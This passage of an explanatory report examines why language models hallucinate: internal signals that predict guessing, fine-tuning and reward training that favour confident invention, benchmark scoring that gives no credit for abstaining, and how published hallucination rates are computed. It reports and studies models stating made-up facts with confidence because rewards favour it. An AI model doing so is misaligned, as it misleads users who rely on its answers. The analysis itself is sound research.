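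The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, before any post-training. This agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that the distinction between known and unknown names forms during pretraining.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. They could again predict hallucinations from between two and nine of 348,160 neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.81 for trivia, but only 0.63 for questions based on web searches.

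The evidence that these particular neurons are special was much weaker. Of the 22 neurons examined in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had left out, so others might have worked almost as well. Training the classifier on slightly different samples noticeably changed which neurons it selected, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the selected neurons have a causal effect. It does confirm this in a narrow sense, but the effect is small and doesn't make the answers more accurate. Their scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the drop could partly reflect the model guessing less often. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately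 would show whether it does.

### A warning about guessing is not a test of truth

These signals seem to measure something like familiarity or agreement, not truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) claims in its subtitle that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. If that is right, a false answer built from well-learned associations could produce internal states much like those of a true one. Haiku's answer about Karpathy may be an example, since it combined a famous name in deep learning with a famous paper in the same field.

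Obeso and colleagues found similar evidence when they had one model read another's text and used the reading model's probe to flag invented names. The probe worked nearly as well as it did on the reading model's own text, with AUROC scores typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The reading model hadn't chosen those names, so the probe can't have depended on a trace of that model's own guessing. It may instead have detected whether the names were familiar or fitted their context.

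Signals can also fail when the subject changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for truthfulness generally don't carry over to new tasks, although probes trained on one set of factual questions often work on another. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), every detector tested did no better than chance on data unlike its training data. Farquhar and colleagues found that a trained classifier did worse on a different question set, which is one reason they preferred a method that needs no training examples.

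Obeso and colleagues' probes generalized better. The 70B model's simplest probe scored 0.87 on medical answers and 0.86 on mathematics problems, though it was trained on neither. The difference may come from what the detectors look for. The paper on broad detectors recommends defining hallucination more narrowly and focusing on specific stretches of text, and Obeso and colleagues' method does both. The paper also says that its results don't prove that a general detector is impossible.

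Even a perfect detector of guessing would miss the copied mistake about *The Salt Orchard*, because the film would be familiar to the model and its answers would agree with each other. Someone could find the mistake only by checking the name against a source outside the model, such as the film's credits.

None of these experiments examined the internals of a leading model of 2026. The internal studies cover Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models with up to 70 billion weights, and outsiders can't repeat them on a model whose weights the developer keeps private. Anthropic has written that language models use specific neural patterns to distinguish known from unknown people, citing a study by Ferrando and colleagues in which the largest model had 9 billion weights. The distinction may well exist in much larger models, but changing these patterns already had less effect in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B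 version. Semantic entropy is easier to test on closed models because researchers can estimate it from the answers alone, as they did with GPT-4.

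## Why does further training not remove the habit of guessing?

Post-training does teach models to decline some questions, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when a user asked about Michael Batkin. But other parts of post-training encourage guessing. The example answers may contain facts that the model never learned, and raters may prefer a confident made-up answer to an admission of ignorance. Developers also compare models on tests where a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

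### Imitating people who know the answer

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers from people or other models. Suppose one example correctly names the director of *The Salt Orchard*, the invented film, although the model has never learned the name. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to produce a name whether or not it has learned the right one.

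In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the model each question 170 times, with varying prompts and temperatures, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers that contained different shares of unknown facts.

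The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, when a model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm, since leaving them out gave nearly the same result. The harm came later, as the models learned them. A straight line fits the results well:

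$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here accuracy is a percentage, and $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it.

The models also lost facts they had started with. For some test questions, the base model had given the right answer every time at temperature 0. A copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of those questions right if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A copy fine-tuned only on well-known facts stayed above 98%.

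This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model less accurate, but weaker evidence that it teaches a habit of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy on new questions as a stand-in for hallucination, and accuracy can fall because new facts interfere with old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues conclude in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that such interference is a main cause of the decline. When they taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect. Self-distillation, in which the model also learns from its own earlier outputs, reduced the damage.

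Two papers review other work that does point to a habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers that went with unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. *PRISM* (2026) describes a finding that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts led models to give generic, plausible answers even when they had stored the right one. Both causes could operate at once.

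If the mismatch between the examples and the model's knowledge is the problem, developers can rewrite the examples. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stick to What You Know*, using a small open model, the base version of Qwen 3 4B, and 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a collection made by volunteers. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each example answer into single claims and turns each claim into five questions. The base model answers each question twice, and another model then removes the claims that the base model can't consistently recall. If too little remains, the new answer can be a refusal.

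They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Each figure for unsupported claims below is calculated from the other two figures.

| Example answers used in fine-tuning | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| The base model's own answers, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
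| Original answers, keeping claims the model found probable | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims but also about half of the supported ones, mostly because the model now refused half the requests. Becker and colleagues say that almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. But some of the improvement may come from the refusals among the new examples rather than from removing unknown claims.

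The older method in the third row avoids that problem. It keeps only claims to which the model gives a high enough probability, and it cut unsupported claims by about a third with hardly any refusals and almost no loss of supported claims. This suggests that ordinary example answers encourage some avoidable invention. But more than half of the claims in the resulting biographies still lacked support, so fixing the examples leaves most of the problem unsolved.

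### Rewards for answers that look good

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train the model with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the responses that the second model rates highly more probable. This can teach a model to admit ignorance if raters reward it for doing so. But a rater who doesn't check the facts may prefer a review that names a director and describes a scene to one that leaves them out.

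According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a model will learn to produce detailed inventions if the reward in this kind of training favours length and confidence over accuracy. How far real rewards do so depends on the raters and their instructions, so the paper's unqualified statement that this training rewards confident responses regardless of correctness goes too far.

The evidence about automated raters is clearer. WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, uses language models to grade responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing invented facts. They also note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong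 answers, even in mathematics. WildBench is a test, but a developer who used its instructions to train a model would be rewarding hallucination.

Rewards can also reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the effective remedies. In the biography test, Alibaba's own finished assistant of the same size, Qwen 3 Instruct, made 6,100 supported claims and about 4,000 unsupported ones, and refused 243 requests. It made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than the model fine-tuned on the original answers. Alibaba's training differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewards, but it does show that a model can go through extensive post-training and invent much less.

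### Why guessing wins on a test

Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the one they pick. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability $p$ of being correct scores $p$ points on average, while abstaining scores 0. If the probability that Nils Aaberg directed *The Salt Orchard* is 0.30, guessing his name is worth 0.3 points. Even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point, so over 10,000 such questions a model that always guesses would score about 27 points on average, and one that always abstains would score 0.

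Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. There are finitely many possible answers and one of them is correct, so at least one has a probability above zero. Search doesn't change the argument, because a guess still has a higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

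To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them combined existing tests, and the other two were SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. After removing overlaps, they had ten tests:

| Tests | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam | Right or wrong | None |
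| WildBench | 1 to 10 | Partial |

The Nature version keeps the same ten tests and conclusion. It adds that one of the four leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025, so the survey describes what was influential then.

The survey covers only headline scores. HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the correct answer. For example, one question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Some of the ten tests also have little to do with invented facts. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and a model seldom has a reason to abstain from such a task.

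Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that this measure can't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score while hallucinating constantly. If a model instead answered every question correctly with 0% confidence, it would have the worst possible score despite never hallucinating.

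### Two small models on the same test

In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The last two rows are calculated from their figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 24% | 46% |
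| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the newer model scores far higher, and any penalty above about 0.04 points is enough to put it ahead. With the one-point penalty, both models score worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, which would score zero.

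Kalai and colleagues later ran the test again, referring to the newer model as GPT-5-mini. It got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When instructed to make a best guess, it abstained on only 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right. The two models were therefore about equally good at these questions, and most of the difference in their error rates came from how readily they guessed.

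The rerun also suggests that GPT-5-mini had been choosing sensibly when to abstain. About 43% of its voluntary answers were right. Telling it to guess added roughly 62 answers per 100 questions, and only about 6 of those 62 were right. If it had abstained at random, both groups of answers would have had the same success rate.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for errors. Some exams do this, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. If an error costs $L$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is worth

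$$p - L(1-p)$$

on average. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The table shows the threshold for each penalty and the average score for answers with three different probabilities.

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if $p$ is above | $p = 0.30$ | $p = 0.80$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
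| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in Nature.)

Penalizing errors is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how developers do it. First, the prompt should state the penalty, making the question an *open rubric*. Otherwise, nothing in the prompt shows whether the test calls for a best guess or for caution, and the score depends partly on whether the model's default happens to match the hidden rule. When the penalty is stated, the same model can guess freely in one test and abstain in another.

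They also want the penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on, not only to specialist hallucination tests. A developer whose model does well on one hallucination test but drops on nine accuracy leaderboards still has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

The same rule can be written into a question as a reward for abstaining. A correct answer then earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns $t = L/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the error penalty it replaces. For a penalty of 3, abstaining earns 0.75, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because the incentive is easier to understand, and they used it in their main experiment.

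### Four leading models and a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the method, a simple relative of semantic entropy, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the software gives the first answer. Otherwise, it gives "I don't know".

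The table shows points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. The error column is calculated from the scores. "Unstated" means the prompt contained only the question.

| Model | Accuracy, unstated | Errors, unstated | Score at $L=1$, unstated | Score at $L=0$, stated | Score at $L=1$, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
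| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When no rule was stated, the check cut GPT-5's errors from 44 to 14 per 100 questions and its correct answers from 49 to 42. Most users would probably welcome that exchange, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show only the drop in correct answers. All four models lost accuracy when the check was used without the rule. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at both penalties in the table, and also at penalties of 3 and 9.

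When the penalty was zero, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers had the model choose the better of two answers instead of withholding inconsistent ones. The improvement of one or two points shows that choosing between two answers helps a little, not that models can abstain without lowering their scores. The open rubric matters because it determines which of the two procedures the software uses.

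Even without the check, stating the rule at a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. Claude Opus 4.5, which had abstained on about a third of the questions by default, gained 9 points of accuracy when told to make its best guess. Its low accuracy in the first column therefore understates what it had learned.

The models responded less well to high stakes. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 75% likely to be correct, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were correct. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

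### Objections to the proposal

A chatbot that often declines to answer may lose users to one that always answers. With the check and no stated rule, GPT-5 would have declined about 44% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with about 7% without the check. The experiment didn't measure how users would react. Kalai and colleagues can reply that the right threshold depends on the use, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. But people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with no stated rule are more realistic in this respect. Testing with an open rubric can show that a model is able to hold back when told to, but someone still has to decide how cautious it should be when the user doesn't say.

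Checking also takes computing power. The consistency check needs two answers and a judgment for each question, and the experiment cost $2,778.56, or about three cents per question under each rubric. That would add up for a service with many millions of users. However, that cost is specific to this check, which the researchers chose for its simplicity. Stating the rule in one extra sentence in the prompt was enough to improve every model's score at a penalty of 1.

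More seriously, the proposal requires models to act on their own confidence, which they may misjudge, and the negative scores show that leading models did. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a reason for open rubrics, since ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden the problem. They also argue that judging one's own limits can be easier than knowing the answer. Their example is a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline a question in it, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to work out how far to trust its answer. Their argument is reasonable when a model knows nothing about the subject, but most of the film examples involve partial knowledge. The consistency check also misses mistakes that a model repeats, as semantic entropy does.

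The scoring rule fits short questions better than reviews. A review with nine correct details and one invented scene is only partly right, and leaving out the scene would be better than refusing to write the review. Kalai and colleagues accept that errors in long answers are a matter of degree, and that a model can express doubt by hedging or asking a question as well as by abstaining.

It is also unclear how much benchmark scoring drives training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for test scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they changed the prompts given to finished models and did not train any model under a new scoring rule. On OpenAI's website they also write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI,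 and an explanation that partly blames the field's shared tests is convenient for a developer.

Their own data show that the incentive to guess isn't decisive. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions, although this lowered its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third. Developers can evidently accept a lower score to reduce errors. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The argument is more convincing about why progress is slower than it could be than about why models guess in the first place.

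### Has anyone adopted open rubrics?

In their April 2026 Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues name no developer or leaderboard that had adopted open rubrics. The closest example they give is the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The penalty removes the reward for wild guesses, but they propose also stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which would make it an open rubric. The score also sets a single confidence threshold of 50%, which they consider better than the usual 0% but not right for every use. They also cite Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which presented accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, although the test's creators had not intended it to be used that way.

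## What does a published hallucination rate count?

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). At its highest effort setting, the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the 57% is a share of all the questions, while the 86% is a share of only those that GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly.

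### Three formulas for the same answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort responses into four groups: $c$ correct answers, $p$ partially correct answers, $i$ incorrect answers and $a$ abstentions. A partially correct answer is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. We can divide the incorrect answers by three different totals:

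$$\text{share of all questions} = \frac{i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{share of questions attempted} = \frac{i}{c+p+i}$$

$$\text{share of questions not answered correctly} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Artificial Analysis uses the last formula. Partial answers appear only in its denominator, so answering "25" lowers the rate as much as answering "I don't know".

GPT-5.5 failed to give a correct answer to 43% of the questions. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all questions. The remaining 6% were abstentions and partial answers. The AA-Omniscience Index confirms this. It is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gave GPT-5.5 an Index of 20, which is 57 minus 37.

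The table also applies the formulas to SimpleQA results for two older models, taken from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). All figures are percentages.

| | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57 | 37 | 37 | 37 to 39 | 86 |
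| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 38 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, SimpleQA | 5 | 20 | 20 | 79 | 21 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

(GPT-5.5's share of attempted questions depends on how many of the remaining 6% were partial answers.)

Claude 3 Haiku gave a third as many wrong answers as GPT-4o, but only because it declined three-quarters of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than GPT-4o. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong. Dividing wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, shows how often it gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one.

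That last measure can mislead at both ends of the scale. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a rate of 100%, while one that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that probably declined to answer almost every question. The Index doesn't fully solve this problem. A model that always abstained would score 0 on it, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

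OpenAI calculates its hallucination rate differently. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives o4-mini a "hallucination rate" of 75% on SimpleQA without stating the denominator. The denominator is evidently all questions, because OpenAI reported in a later summary that o4-mini answered 75% of all SimpleQA questions wrongly. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, the same answers would give a rate of about 99%.

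### How the main tests work

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI chose to be difficult for its own models. The question writers had to choose questions with a single short answer that wouldn't change over time. They then looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if none of the four was wrong. OpenAI kept a question only if a second person independently gave the same answer.

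A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A false answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, a response that names the right footballer is still incorrect if it adds a false guess such as "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure".

SimpleQA does not test long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares short and long answers that call for the same facts, and finds that almost all the models tested were more accurate in the short ones. A film review written by a model may therefore be less reliable than the model's answers to short questions about the same film.

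**PersonQA** is an in-house OpenAI test about people. Its narrow subject makes it a poor substitute for SimpleQA, which also covers science, politics, art and television.

The original **AA-Omniscience** test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and removed or revised those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, which is close to an open rubric. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models. The test excludes web search and avoids trivia, so it has little relevance to questions about film plots.

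Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has only 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. Most models score lower on this version because the questions are harder, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. New rates are therefore not comparable with GPT-5.5's 86%.

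**Vectara's test.** Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarise using only what they contain. Its own detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of a model's summaries that score below 0.5, excluding refusals. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

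This test measures faithfulness, not factuality, so a summary that repeats an article's mistake passes. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and Kalai and colleagues found that it answered 28% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. The two rates count different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether the model is better at summarising than at recalling facts.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. This test is closer to ordinary use than a quiz is, but it covers only the kinds of requests that ChatGPT users make. Outsiders can't repeat it without similar conversations.

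### Wrong reference answers and grading mistakes

If the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point. To check SimpleQA, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of these answers as incorrect. The grader was wrong in 15 of those cases and the person in 13, while the other 28 were due to problems with the questions. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. One faulty question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian exhibition, but it was shown at one in both 2014 and 2015.

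Google researchers found more problems when they built a cleaner version of the test, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They first removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded) and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 of these, or 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's 3% was wrong, because the two groups used different standards. The Google researchers had also favoured questions that three leading models all answered incorrectly, and these were more likely to be faulty because every model is likely to get a faulty question wrong.

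Cleaning the benchmark changed the same model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as Haas and colleagues removed bad questions and accepted numerical answers within a margin. It then fell to 55.6 when they removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer. Google makes Gemini, so it had an interest in the result, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on the original SimpleQA.

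The grader can also be wrong when the reference answer is right. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two grades. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA grader mark the same responses ten times, then read those whose marks varied most. One question asked how many years Burt worked in the Optics and Design department in the series *Severance*. The reference answer is 7, but a model replied that the show never states the exact number. That reply could count as either an abstention or a false claim about the show, and the choice affects the hallucination rate.

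These mistakes matter more as models improve. In OpenAI's check, the grader wrongly failed only 1.5% of the third person's answers, but these made up 27% of all the answers it marked incorrect. Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong and a model answers every question correctly. Its measured error rate would be 3%, but its hallucination rate under Artificial Analysis' formula would be 100%, because every answer not marked correct would be marked wrong.

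The grader for ChatGPT traffic is harder to assess. OpenAI had people judge claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, the company concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. Even if so, the 25% disagreement is large compared with the 4.5% of claims that the grader marked as wrong for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact percentage, as long as the grader makes similar errors on each model.

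### Leaked questions and hard questions

OpenAI published SimpleQA's questions and answers in 2024. If they end up in a model's training data, the model can learn the answers without getting better at similar questions. Its measured error rate would then understate how often it gets equally difficult questions on other subjects wrong. Vectara keeps its articles private to avoid this problem, and Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. But outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes, as Haas and colleagues did with SimpleQA's public ones.

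When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, scores on its public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991. The public questions had only just come out, so this result provides a baseline but doesn't rule out later leaks. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public questions were probably in its training data.

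Difficult questions, by contrast, raise the rate. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience need them because a test that every leading model passes can't distinguish between those models. GPT-5.5's error rate of 37% is for questions meant to be answerable only by experts, so it doesn't mean that 37% of the model's replies to ordinary users are false.

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly without web access. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of the model's claims contained an error on prompts like those of ChatGPT users, with browsing on. The easier prompts probably explain part of the gap. Browsing also helps, and the 4.5% is a share of claims rather than answers.

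### Counting claims or whole answers

Suppose a film review makes twenty factual claims and one is false, such as a scene that isn't in the film. The error rate is 5% if we count claims and 100% if we count reviews. Across 100 reviews with twenty claims each, a claim-level rate of 5% means 100 false claims. Every review has an error if each contains one of them, but only 5% of reviews do if all 100 are in the same five reviews.

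A model can also lower its claim-level rate by padding. If it adds twenty easy facts to the review, such as the director's name and the year of release, the rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though the invented scene remains. If whole answers are counted instead, a model can lower its rate by writing less. Vectara counts whole summaries, so it reports their average length and tells models to keep each summary to at most a fifth of the article's length.

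OpenAI reports its traffic figures by claim and by response. For o3, an earlier reasoning model, 12.7% of claims contained an error, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major error. The figures for gpt-5-thinking were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the rate fell by 65% by claim and 78% by response.

The response figures exclude minor errors, and the grader decides which errors are minor. In a film review, for example, a grader might treat a wrong release year as minor but an invented scene as major. O3 made about nine claims per response, so if its errors had been spread at random, about 70% of its responses would have contained at least one error. The reported 22.0% is lower partly because it counts only major errors, and probably also because errors cluster in some responses.

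## Have hallucination rates fallen from one model version to the next?

Hallucination rates have broadly fallen, but unevenly. The leading models of late 2026 answer far more factual questions correctly than those of 2024, and most give fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. But some new versions did worse than the ones they replaced, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and an update to ChatGPT's free model in October 2026. No single test covers the whole period, so the evidence consists of several short series of results that can't be combined into one.

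### From GPT-3.5 to o1

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model scored 40% higher than its latest GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests. The 40% is the relative increase in score, not the reduction in hallucinations. OpenAI's technical report puts the gain at 19 percentage points. Together, the two figures imply that scores rose from roughly 48% to 67%, so the share of failed answers fell from about 52% to 33%, or by a little over a third. OpenAI had written the questions to provoke errors and kept them private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison.

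SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in October 2024, provides a better series. OpenAI tested the models without web access, and each figure below is a percentage of all the questions. The figures come from the SimpleQA paper and OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

| Model | Published | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 38 | 61 | 1 |
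| o1 | December 2024 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 | 79 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, retested | August 2025 | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| o3, retested | August 2025 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| o4-mini, retested | August 2025 | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22 | 26 | 52 |

Wrong answers fell by 17 points from GPT-4o to o1, about half from more correct answers and half from more abstentions. But o3's error rate also fell, from 51% in April to 46% in August, when the same model was retested. A difference of a few points between two models in different reports may therefore not reflect a real difference between them.

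### The rise at o3 and o4-mini

O3 gave more wrong answers than o1 on SimpleQA, and the increase was larger on PersonQA, OpenAI's in-house test about people. The first two columns below, in percent, come from the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The card doesn't say what its "hallucination rate" is a percentage of, but the figures are consistent with a percentage of all questions, and the last two columns are based on that reading.

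| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |

Results on this test also vary between runs, since o1 had scored 20% in its own system card four months earlier. That variation is much too small to explain a rise from 16% to 33%.

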